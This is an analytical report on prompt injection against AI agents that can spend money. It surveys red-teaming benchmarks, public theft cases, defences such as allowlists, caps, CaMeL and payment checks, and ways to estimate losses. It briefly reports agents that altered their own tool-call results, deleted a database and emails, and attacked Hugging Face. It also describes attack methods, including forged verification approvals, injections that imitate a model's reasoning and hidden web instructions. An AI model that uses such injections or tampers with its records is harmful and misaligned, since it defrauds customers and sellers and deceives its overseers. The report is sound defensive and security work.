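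OpenAI has since developed an automated attacker that does adapt. The model, GPT-Red, learned to write attacks through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. A company that relied on the human testers' results would have underestimated GPT-Red's success rate by a factor of more than six.

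An early version of GPT-Red also found a new type of direct injection that imitates a model's reasoning. According to The Hacker News (2026), these attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can evidently make a known attack much less effective. But if Ye and colleagues are right that models judge text by how it sounds, another kind of imitation could work until someone finds it and trains against it.

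In a test closer to retail, GPT-Red attacked an autonomous agent that ran a vending machine. It practised first in a simulation, where failures cost nothing and alerted nobody. It then achieved all three of its goals with the real agent: lowering the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new $100 item at that price and cancelling another customer's order. The attack never broke the minimum price of $0.50, but that minimum was far too low to protect a $100 item.

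Newer models also do better against adaptive attackers. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. However, coding was already a strong area for Anthropic's models. Anthropic reports that the closely related Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

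### A shopping test that asks who is harmed

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, included tasks in a simulated bank account. It was an important early test of agents with access to money, but the models it tested are now several generations old. Like most such benchmarks, it measured whether an attack worked and whether the user's task suffered. It did not measure harm to anyone else.

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on shopping agents by victim. Its benchmark, StakeBench, released in June 2026, uses a simulated online shop with a working search, checkout and order system. For indirect attacks, the attacker can write only where a real customer or seller could, such as in a review or a product description.

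The attacks on users cause unwanted purchases, tamper with orders or leak personal data. Those on sellers distort reviews and ratings, cancel orders or inflate them. The shopping platform is harmed when an agent skips a required step, exceeds its authority or gets stuck in a loop.

The researchers tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 3,168 runs. Indirect attacks succeeded about 42% to 69% of the time. Attacks on sellers succeeded most often. Attacks on users succeeded in about half the runs and mostly left the original task intact, so a user could receive the right product without learning that the agent had also given away their address.

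Both of these date from 2025, so current leading models would probably do better. The distribution of harm is a more lasting problem. If injected text makes a customer's agent cancel an order, the seller loses the sale, even though the seller did not choose the agent and cannot improve its model. The customer's record may show only a cancelled order, so an analyst who measured losses from the customer's side alone would miss most of the loss.

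### The Agent Money Benchmark

Resisting injected instructions is only part of spending money well. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Chen, Hsieh and Fu gave 12 models a small budget and 80 tasks that involved buying financial data. The agents paid in USDC, a stablecoin, but the sellers were simulated and many purchases cost a tenth of a cent. Software compared each payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report.

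Nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once. The most effective trap was a request to pay again for data the agent had already bought, which worked in 52 of 108 encounters. Charging more than the listed price had a lower success rate but worked the most times, in 60 of 343 encounters. These two traps accounted for 112 of the 141 successes. Other traps included lookalike payees and deliveries of the wrong data.

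These traps include more than prompt injection. A seller can send a second bill without any hidden instruction, just as dishonest suppliers have long sent duplicate invoices to human clerks. An agent that ignores every injected command could still pay twice, so it also has to check its own receipts.

Results differed widely between models, even models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Sonnet passed every task that mainly tested budgeting but only seven of the 26 that tested it against dishonest sellers, so a company could easily see that it budgets well and wrongly assume it would also handle dishonest sellers well.

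Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra failed only one task each, and none of them made a payment or budget error. GPT-6 Astra avoided all 127 traps it encountered. But PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 7.6% of the time and against Claude Fable 5.2 10.0% of the time, so a model that is careful with sellers can still follow hidden instructions in a document.

The scores need careful interpretation because a model can fail a task and still spend less of its client's money than one that passes. In one published example, a seller asked for another $0.001 for a document the agent had already bought. Sonnet paid and failed, spending $0.013 on the whole task. Opus refused, bought the document from another seller for $0.010 and passed, but spent $0.022 in total. Refusing the charge was still sensible as a general policy.

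Chen and colleagues also estimate how much of every $100 each model wasted, from $21.0 for Claude Fable 5.2 to $70.8 for GPT-6 Luna. The estimates include the cost of running the model, part of which counts as waste when a research answer loses marks, so they are not estimates of theft. Almost all of Fable's $21 comes from research answers that lost marks. Each model attempted each task only once. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, sells access to models through its own service.

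### Recorded losses

Outside tests, very few public cases involve an attacker's text and a transfer of money. The table lists three of them.

| Date | Case | What the agent could do | Method | Sum | Recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Freysa | Release a prize fund | Direct injection by a contestant | About $47,000 | None sought, because the money was a prize | Strong: a public game with a public transfer |
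| 2026 | Grok and Bankrbot | Trigger cryptocurrency transfers through another program | Text that led one chatbot to produce a payment instruction for the other | About $150,000 | Unclear | Fair: the blockchain shows the transfer but not the reason for it |
| Reported July 2026 | Two campaigns found by Zscaler | Browse the web and make payments | Indirect injection in malicious websites | No figure | None reported | Weak on losses: no named victim or amount |

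Freysa was a game in which an agent controlled a prize fund and had instructions never to release it. Contestants paid a fee for every message, and part of each fee went into the fund. After 481 messages had failed, the next one persuaded the agent that its tool for sending money was meant for receiving it. Only 0.2% of the attempts succeeded, but there was no limit on the payment, so that one success emptied the fund.

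It is debatable whether Freysa counts as a loss event, because the organisers expected somebody to win and the contestants chose to pay for their attempts. It is good evidence that injected text can move real money, but a normal business would not invite hundreds of people to attack its agent and let them read each other's attempts.

The Grok and Bankrbot case is a better example of an unwanted loss. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people on the social network X, and Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts there. An attacker got Grok to produce text that Bankrbot treated as an instruction to pay. Neither chatbot needed all the powers of a payment agent for this to work, because Grok could post in its own name and Bankrbot could move the money.

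The campaigns that Zscaler, a cybersecurity company, reported are closer to ordinary web use. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* describes malicious websites with hidden instructions that made agents send unauthorised payments and trust fake sites. It classifies the campaigns as an incident with actual financial harm. However, its summary is AI-generated and gives no figure for the losses, so it is much better evidence that criminals are attempting these attacks than that they are making money from them.

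The invoice fraud campaign of October 2026 does not belong in the table because there is no report that anyone paid. The *Wall Street Journal* vending machine lost real money, partly to manipulation, but its owners had invited journalists to test it.

Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, transferred about $450,000 in 2026, three times the sum in the Grok and Bankrbot case. Reports described the transfer as an error by the agent, not as a prompt injection, so it belongs in a separate category. Including it would more than triple the recorded losses without adding information about attackers. It does show that an agent with too much authority can lose a large sum without any attack.

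Reported cryptocurrency values can also be misleading. Reporters often multiply the number of tokens by the latest market price, but a recipient who sells a large quantity of a little-traded token at once may get much less.

### How serious is the record?

The sums transferred in the Freysa case and the Grok and Bankrbot case total about $197,000. That is less than the average combined loss from two business email compromise complaints to the FBI in 2025, when the bureau received nearly 25,000 such complaints. On these figures, a company worried about payment fraud would benefit more from training its clerks than from focusing on its chatbot.

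Sceptics can also point to the type of victim. Experimental cryptocurrency agents may hold the keys to a wallet and pay strangers without anyone's approval, whereas a normal accounts department has supplier records, payment limits and a bank that may question an odd transfer. Criminals can also make plenty of money by deceiving people, so they have little need to learn a new technique.

Most of the best-known failures of AI agents have not involved payments caused by prompt injection. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) gives three prominent examples of harm: a coding agent deleted a company's database, another agent deleted a researcher's emails, and OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The list is only illustrative, but it includes no payment caused by prompt injection, and a large theft of that kind would have been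 an obvious example.

Some larger figures don't contradict this. Cross cites an IBM estimate of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. That is the cost of a breach, which can include investigation and lost customers, rather than the amount an agent paid to a criminal. An average across known breaches also doesn't show how often such breaches happen.

The public record is likely to be short even if the problem is more common than the known cases suggest. Transfers on a public blockchain are visible to anyone, so cryptocurrency cases are easier to discover and confirm. A packaging company that sends £40,000 to the wrong account can deal with its bank privately. If it does report the fraud, the case will probably be recorded as an ordinary invoice scam. The predominance of cryptocurrency cases may therefore be due as much to their visibility as to their frequency.

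Victims may also be unable to determine what caused a loss. An investigator needs the text the model read and a reliable list of its tool calls, but Hua and colleagues note that a customer may have to get those records from the provider it is complaining about. They also cite an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The case was unusual, but it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what happened.

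The number of public cases is weak evidence of how many thefts have occurred. In an invented example, 5,000 companies have payment agents, each agent faces one serious attack a year, and 2% of the attacks move money. That makes 100 thefts a year. If one victim in 50 discloses the theft, two cases become public. Two cases would also become public if only two thefts occurred and both victims disclosed them.

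The low total is also weak evidence about what will happen when millions of agents can pay people, because the existing cases come from a period when few could. Google made Gemini's task feature available for free only in November 2026, and many of the other payment systems are almost as new.

There is no good evidence so far of large losses from injected payments, and claims of an epidemic are guesses. But the rarity of known thefts does not show that payment agents are hard to deceive. Laboratory tests measure that more directly, and even good models sometimes fail them. A company should treat the rarity of known thefts as evidence about how often criminals have attacked, and test its own system to estimate what would happen if they attacked it.

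### Can anyone remove the weakness?

David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications. It says it is unclear whether any foolproof way to prevent it exists, because models work partly by chance.

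OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls prompt injection "a frontier security challenge". A month later, the company updated its Atlas browser agent after its own testers found a new class of attacks. OpenAI still expected the threat to persist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

Success rates could still keep falling. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection and agrees that developers' training seems to make attacks much harder. If the attempts were independent and typical of future ones, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But a more skilled attacker might use a method unlike any of the 6,000 attempts, and the estimate would not apply to it. GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.1 show how large the difference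 between attackers can be.

Willison therefore still advises against using a language model in any system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. A low success rate may be acceptable for an agent that buys phone chargers on a card with a $50 limit. It is much less acceptable for one that can send a company's whole balance by instant transfer, because a single successful attack could empty the account.

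## Controls that stop injected text from moving money

A business can try to make its model harder to fool, which lowers the chance of a fraudulent tool call. It can also limit what a fooled model can do by using authorisation checks, which apply the same rules whether or not an attacker has fooled the model. David C recommends concentrating on these limits. A company that pays bills automatically will normally want both kinds of control.

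### Making the model harder to fool

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by where they act. Developers can train the model to give less weight to instructions in outside material. They can also leave the model unchanged and alter what it reads. For example, a separate filter might remove suspicious instructions from an invoice, or software might repeat the user's request after the invoice text. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it more easily. All of these methods rely on learned behaviour, either in the main model or in the filter, so none is guaranteed to work.

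These defences have done badly against attackers who study them first. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes how Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time, and beat spotlighting more than 95% of the time. Louck and colleagues attacked their own text scanner in a similar way. Two language models that could see the scanner's verdicts repeatedly rewrote instructions to alter a shopping cart, and 79% of these instructions got past the scanner.

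These defences are still useful because other controls don't have to catch the attacks the model ignores. They also help against attacks that never reach a payment check, such as one that makes an assistant write a misleading summary for a clerk. But David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right.

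### Allowlists and caps

The simplest authorisation checks are an allowlist of recipients and a cap on the amount. If an agent can pay only 40 existing suppliers, the allowlist blocks a payment to the attacker's account however persuasive the injected text is.

Hua and colleagues point out that such rules could have decided two of the large cryptocurrency cases without anyone working out why the agent paid. The stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens had asked for only about $320, and a $500 cap would have limited the mistake to $500. A cap gives little protection if an outsider can raise it, and in the Grok and Bankrbot case, the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital token that increased its permissions.

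*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. A limit in the agent's software covers only payments that pass through that software, while a limit at the wallet or bank covers every payment from the account.

A system that caps each payment also needs a cap on the total. The total is harder to enforce because two payments checked against the remaining budget at the same moment may both go through, even if their sum exceeds it. *TrustBound* (2026) avoids this by reserving an allowance before any work starts. If one task reserves $300 of a $500 travel budget, other tasks can reserve only $200 between them. The $300 stays reserved even if somebody stops the task, because the agent may already have spent it. TrustBound's software also takes the price only from the signed checkout. It rejects a $200 checkout that arrives with a separate statement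 giving the price as $1.

Allowlists also need maintenance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies wrote, describes an imaginary company that gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the payments. The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit an old permission if software checks it only at start-up and not at each call. For the same reason, a company should remove suppliers it no longer uses from its allowlist.

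An allowlist is often impractical for an agent that buys from unfamiliar shops, so the cap has to do most of the work there.

### New bank details

An allowlist is only as reliable as the process for adding to it. In the Hartley Paper example, hidden text defeated an allowlist by making the assistant change the supplier record first. An agent that reads invoices should therefore not have the update tool. It can still request a change to the details, but the old account number stays in force until somebody has confirmed the new one.

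A model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges, according to a principle David C quotes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails an invoice cannot edit the supplier record, so an agent reading the email should not be able to edit that record either.

Companies usually confirm new bank details with a call-back, in which an employee telephones the supplier. The FBI recommends using a second channel for any change of account information. Its archived guide *Business email compromise* adds that the caller should look up the number independently, because a fraudster who supplies a false account can easily supply a false telephone number too. JPMorgan is stricter and recommends using contact details the company already has, since criminals can also create fake websites and search results. An agent that searches the web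 for the supplier's number could therefore find the fraudster's instead.

Genuine changes of bank account are much rarer than invoices, so a company could make a call for every change without using much staff time.

Commerce Bank's *Recognizing business email compromise scams* recommends that two people approve every payment request and every change to a supplier's account details. This is a form of what accountants call separation of duties, where no one person can both set up a payee and pay it. Anthropic found with its shop that two agents running on the same model are a poor substitute for two people, because the same text may deceive both agents.

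### Human approval

The six agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Human approval protects a payment only if the agent cannot complete it itself, as research reported in PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) confirms.

The approver also has to read what they approve, and somebody who confirms sixty routine payments a day will probably stop looking closely. It makes more sense to reserve approval for first payments to an account, changes of bank details and unusually large sums, which ordinary software can identify.

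### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Allowlists and caps inspect a finished tool call. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, also controls how the call is produced. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as a combination of Willison's earlier idea of using two language models and a system that tracks where each piece of data came from.

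The first model, called privileged, sees the user's request but never the invoice. It writes a short program for the task. The second model, called quarantined, reads the invoice but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs a detail. A simplified program for Hartley's bill might be:

```
invoice = find_invoice("Hartley Paper")
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice)
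account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
pay(recipient = account, amount = amount)
```

The privileged model wrote these four steps before any model read the invoice, so hidden text cannot add a fifth step that forwards an email or pays a second bill. The hidden text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, and the last step would then pay the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who is allowed to read it, and checks those labels before every tool call. A rule against paying an account number taken from an email would block the payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL's checks can catch.

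Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that examines the whole program before any of it runs. One of their rules reads:

**AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))**

Under this rule, the program must never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source, whichever route it takes. The program above breaks the rule twice. The checking software rejects it and reports the offending route, and the privileged model can then try again, for example by taking the account number from the supplier record. The amount is harder to fix because it normally comes from the invoice, which is untrusted. A company could take the amount from the purchase order instead, or write a looser rule that accepts an invoice total up to a cap.

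CaMeL makes agents somewhat less capable and more expensive to run. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that on the AgentDojo benchmark it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection of the kind CaMeL aims to prevent succeeded. The paper also lists its remaining weaknesses. CaMeL does not try to prevent misleading summaries, and it trusts whatever the user types, including text copied from an attacker's page. It may also have to ask the user for approval when outside text should decide what happens, which brings back the problem of tired approvers.

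CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own CaMeL, and put a hidden instruction in a database. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then included that data in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and sent private information to an outside address. A company would face the same risk if one agent read invoices and wrote instructions for another that paid them.

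Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only slightly for the strongest models. The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is small, but an attacker who knew how the agents communicated would choose the kind of attack that gets through when each agent is protected separately.

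A company that doesn't want to rebuild its agent can add Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes a retest of Progent on a small open model. In the banking tasks, Progent reduced successful attacks from 19.0% to 1.9% without reducing the share of tasks completed. In the workplace messaging tasks, completion fell by more than half. A language model writes Progent's rules, so the testers also tried to trick that model into allowing harmful calls. This attack worked 3.7% of the time in banking, but the difference from 1.9% is too small to mean much. The testers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack might do better.

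### APort Vault

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of payment agents with and without an authorisation check. Between March and August 2026, members of the public competed for a $6,500 prize fund by trying to talk an agent at a simulated bank into sending money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models from eight developers. The models, attacks and instructions were the same in both conditions, but in one the software carried out every transfer the model requested, while in the other a check first compared each transfer with the rules.

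The attacks came from five levels of the contest, each with its own payment policy:

| Level | Permitted recipients | Limit per payment | Runs with a payment request, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three | $2,500 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One | $500, with a daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | One | $1,000, with an audit code | 79.4% |
| 5 | None | No payments | 25.3% |

The 79.4% at Level 4 is not a failure rate, because many attackers asked for payments that the agent had been told to make. Its instructions at that level were to process documented transfers to one approved address. The bank's records showed earlier payments to that address, and a verification tool confirmed it. Only 25 of the 34,972 runs (0.07%) sent money to a forbidden recipient. A payment to the approved address could still have been wrong, for example if the attacker had invented the reason for it,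 but Uchibeke did not try to judge that.

Levels 2 to 4 are the useful ones for comparing the two conditions, because they permit some recipients and forbid others.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

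No forbidden payments went through with the check in place, and it still allowed 25,453 of 25,640 transfer requests. It denied the other 187, including 148 for a forbidden recipient. Some runs in the table have no counterpart in the other condition, but the result is the same for the 68,970 pairs that match exactly, which had 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it.

A working check should produce a zero, since the test counted payments to recipients who were not on the list, which the check blocks. The result is mainly evidence that the software worked as intended and that permitted payments continued. Uchibeke says much the same of Level 5, where the rules forbid every payment. With the model alone, 5,362 of 22,320 Level 5 runs completed a payment, but the model had been instructed to try.

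In 112 of the 140 failures, the attacker had forged a message that made it look as though the verification tool had already approved the recipient. Seven of the models fell for this at least once. The check did not read the conversation, so the forgery did not affect it.

A perfect score still leaves some statistical uncertainty. If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. Using all 69,297 runs would give a limit of about 0.004%, but the runs are not independent. Uchibeke replayed each attack on many models, and some contestants submitted many similar attacks. One contestant's session produced 67 of the 140 failures. Uchibeke therefore counts the 790 sessions instead, which gives 3/790, or 0.38% per session. This limit applies to attackers like those in the contest and to a correctly configured check, so it does not cover a company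 that puts the wrong account on its allowlist.

Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments even without the check, but these attackers were competing for a small prize, so the models might still fail against others. The check adds very little delay, with a median of 53 milliseconds per decision according to Uchibeke's earlier work.

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the check, and designed and ran the test. The outcome is easy to verify, though, because software determined it from the recorded payments and Uchibeke published most of the data. The larger limits are that no real money moved, the bank had a single transfer tool, and the attackers typed directly to the agent instead of hiding text in invoices. Every request also came from an attacker, so the test doesn't measure how often the check would block a legitimate customer.

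### A genuine supplier who charges too much

A payment can go to a permitted recipient, stay under the cap and still be too high. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) is a test covering twenty classes of fraud and loss involving agents that spend money. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be but may, for example, charge more than its quoted price, add an invented fee or deliver a cheaper version of the product. An allowlist that includes the seller won't block these payments, and there may be no injected text for a filter to find.

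Srivastava and Paul set their detection software to flag no more than about 10% of honest activity. It flagged 3% of the cases with simple overcharging, compared with 6.5% of the honest ones. There were only 36 overcharging cases, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the software was clearly not detecting overcharging. Even in the benchmark's honest traffic, 14.6% of purchases cost over 15% more than the quoted price, while the dishonest sellers added between 15% and 70%. A price threshold low enough to catch most of the dishonest sellers would also block many honest sales.

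The software did much better where the fraud left a clear trace. It caught every seller who charged again after a failed attempt, because a program can recognise two charges for one purchase. The same check also flagged accidental double charges, which is useful to the customer.

Human review could catch more, but it costs too much for very small payments. The median payment in the data was $0.007 because the agents were buying small online services. Srivastava and Paul assume a review costs $1, which is 143 times the median payment. Running their system on the test traffic would have cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. They put the break-even point near a median payment of $0.05, so the problem does not apply to a £40,000 invoice. For tiny payments, they suggest reviewing an agent once enough suspicious activity has built up, instead of reviewing each payment.

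The traffic was synthetic, although its prices and failure rates came from real data. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI and released their detection software with the benchmark, but they report that the software missed most of the genuine-seller frauds.

A company that uses purchase orders has a better defence than the agents in this test, because three-way matching should catch an invoice that is 30% above the agreed price. Matching will not catch a quote that was 30% too high from the start, because that requires comparing the quote with other suppliers' prices, and a biased assistant may be making that comparison.

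### Checking the cart and questioning the choice

Louck and colleagues propose A-VIP, a defence for AP2 that goes further than an allowlist and a cap. Its first part prevents an agent from looking up another customer's payment methods. The agent requests a single-use token for the current session instead of naming the customer, and the wallet works out who is logged in. Injected text that names somebody else therefore has no effect on the lookup.

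The second part records each listing when the shop displays it, then compares the cart with that record. The products and prices must match, the quantity must fit the user's request, the total must equal the sum of the items, and the money must go to the shop that displayed the product. These checks use only comparisons and arithmetic, so rewording the attack does not help the attacker. They catch the unrequested extra items that AP2's price limit accepted in earlier tests, and they blocked no legitimate purchases in Louck and colleagues' trials.

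These checks cannot catch a biased choice. Louck and colleagues ran them on 68 carts in which a false claim had steered the agent to a more expensive product, and the checks rejected none. Each cart contained a real product at its displayed price, so there was no discrepancy to find.

The third part therefore requires the user to confirm the extra spending if they have not set a budget and the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 biased carts. It also interrupted legitimate shoppers. In 24 requests where the more expensive product was the right answer, it asked for confirmation in all 16 without a stated budget and in none of the eight with one.

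Louck and colleagues recommend stating a budget to avoid these interruptions, since they treat it as permission to spend up to that amount. But a budget also removes warnings the user might want. If a shopper set a $150 budget and the agent picked a $140 pair of shoes, the shopper would not be told about a $90 pair. Without a budget, the shopper would see a warning but would still have to decide whether the more expensive pair was worth another $50, possibly based on the same false claim that misled the agent.

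## Estimating the loss: a worked example

A company can apply the Open FAIR formulas before an incident occurs if it guesses some of the numbers. The two chatbots below are imaginary, and every input is an assumption.

The same company runs both chatbots. The sales chatbot answers customers' questions and has no tools, so the only loss from a successful attack is the time an employee spends dealing with a foolish reply. The invoice agent reads bills and can pay them without approval, so a criminal who successfully attacks it receives a full payment. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) already covers the attack on the invoice agent, with categories for prompt injection as an attack method, cash as an asset and financial fraud as an effect.

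| | Sales chatbot | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (assumed) | 500 | 24 |
| Susceptibility (assumed) | 20% | 1% |
| Cost of each success (assumed) | £10 | £40,000 |
| Loss events a year | 100 | 0.24 |
| Expected loss a year | £1,000 | £9,600 |

The invoice agent causes almost ten times the overall loss of the sales chatbot, although it fails on only one hostile invoice in 100 and the chatbot fails on one attempt in five. An average attempt costs the company £400 against the invoice agent and £2 against the chatbot.

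The agent's susceptibility would have to fall to about 0.1%, or one invoice in 960, to bring its expected loss down to £1,000. Limiting its authority would be easier. If it could pay no more than £4,000 without approval, and the approver caught every fraudulent bill above that, the expected loss would be at most £960 with the same gullible model. (Criminals might respond with more invoices for smaller sums.)

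The number of successful attacks can matter at least as much as the chatbot's authority. If the sales chatbot went viral, as the Watsonville one did, and attracted 5,000 attempts, the loss would be £10,000 at the same success rate.

### How precise is £9,600?

The Open Group requires analysts to record the reasons for their assumptions, and warns that a result cannot be more precise than its inputs. An assumed susceptibility of 1% has one significant digit, so £9,600 should be read as "about £10,000". This example keeps the exact figures only to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

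The standard also recommends ranges wide enough to contain the true value 90% of the time. An analyst can test a range by imagining two bets with the same $1,000 prize. The first wins if the true value falls inside the range, and the second wins if a spun wheel stops on black, which covers 90% of the wheel. If the analyst prefers the second bet, the range is too narrow.

Suppose the company thinks each input for the invoice agent could be four times lower or higher. That means 6 to 96 invoices, a susceptibility of 0.25% to 4%, and a loss of £10,000 to £160,000. Multiplying the three lowest values gives £150 a year, and the three highest give £614,400, but all three inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. If they vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, the 90% range for the expected loss is about £870 to £106,000.

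The average across that range is about £28,000, nearly three times the original estimate of £9,600. If the true figure is a quarter of the estimate, the company loses £7,200 less than it expected, but if it is four times the estimate, the company loses £28,800 more. A company that uses only its best guess for each input can therefore underestimate its average loss.

### When no attack has succeeded

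The 1% is probably the hardest input to defend, because most companies have never seen their agent pay a criminal. Dividing zero successes by the number of tests gives a probability of zero, which is too optimistic. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this:

**estimated probability = (s + 1) / (n + 2)**

Here *s* is the number of successful attacks and *n* is the number of attempts. The rule has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results.

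The rule of three, which Uchibeke used for the contest, instead gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* when no attack has succeeded. The 3 comes from finding the probability *p* at which a run of *n* failures would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases and have not yet seen a particular complication.

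Uchibeke's contest provides a suitable zero, since payment agents behind a recipient check made no forbidden payments in attacks from 790 sessions. If the invoice agent has a similar check, and each hostile invoice is as dangerous as one session, the two rules give:

| Method | Probability | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/792 = 0.126% | £1,212 |
| Rule of three | 3/790 = 0.380% | £3,646 |

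The lower figure should serve as the expected loss. The higher one is for checking whether the company could tolerate a worse result than it expects. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains why an upper limit can mislead when used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for certain genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the researchers' best estimate put it at 5.3%. The supposedly cautious limit therefore made a serious illness look less likely.

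A company could make a similar mistake when deciding whether to buy a security product. If it uses an upper limit on the unprotected agent's susceptibility to estimate the expected loss, the estimate will be too high and the product will look like better value than it is.

Laplace's rule also has a weakness. It assumes that every probability from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test, which implies an even chance that the agent would pay more than half of all attackers. That is implausible for software that blocks unlisted recipients. Another standard "neutral" assumption would halve the estimate to about £607. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend starting from what the analyst already knows, such as the record of a similar system.

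The unit of counting can change the estimate even more. Counting the contest's individual runs instead of its sessions would cut the upper figure from £3,646 to a misleading £42.

Without the check, at least one forbidden payment occurred in 24 of the 790 sessions, or 3.0%, which would cost the invoice agent about £29,200 a year. Only 0.18% of individual runs failed, which would cost about £1,750 a year. The session figure is probably too high for a company with one agent, because a session counts as a failure if any of its attacks worked on any of the 14 models. The run figure treats each invoice as a single attempt, so it may be too low for an attacker who tries repeatedly.

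A company can run its own tests, but a short run without failures is weak evidence that the expected loss is small. After 50 clean tests, Laplace's rule gives the invoice agent an expected loss of about £18,500 a year, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of £57,600. Bringing that limit down to £1,000 would take 2,880 clean tests. Each test would need to use a different attack, because repeating one harmless invoice would show only that the agent handles that invoice safely.

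### From a benchmark to a real company

The contest attacks may differ from those an accounts department would face. By Uchibeke's classification, about 69% claimed some kind of authority or simply asked for a transfer. Few relied on a sequence of tool calls or on several agents working together. The contest bank had no supplier record to change, so the contest could not reproduce the attack in the Hartley Paper example, where the agent sends the right supplier's payment to the wrong account.

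The software around the model can differ as well. At one level of the contest, the check also required a confirmation code that the published version does not enforce. Providers' own filters blocked 582 test runs before the attack reached the model, 538 of them for GPT-6 Astra. A company that used the same model and check but different filters or rules could get a different result.

A benchmark can also overstate how vulnerable an agent would be in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent that were run without the additional safeguards the company applies in production. Opus 5.5 roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document, so a susceptibility estimate based on the older model might already be too high.

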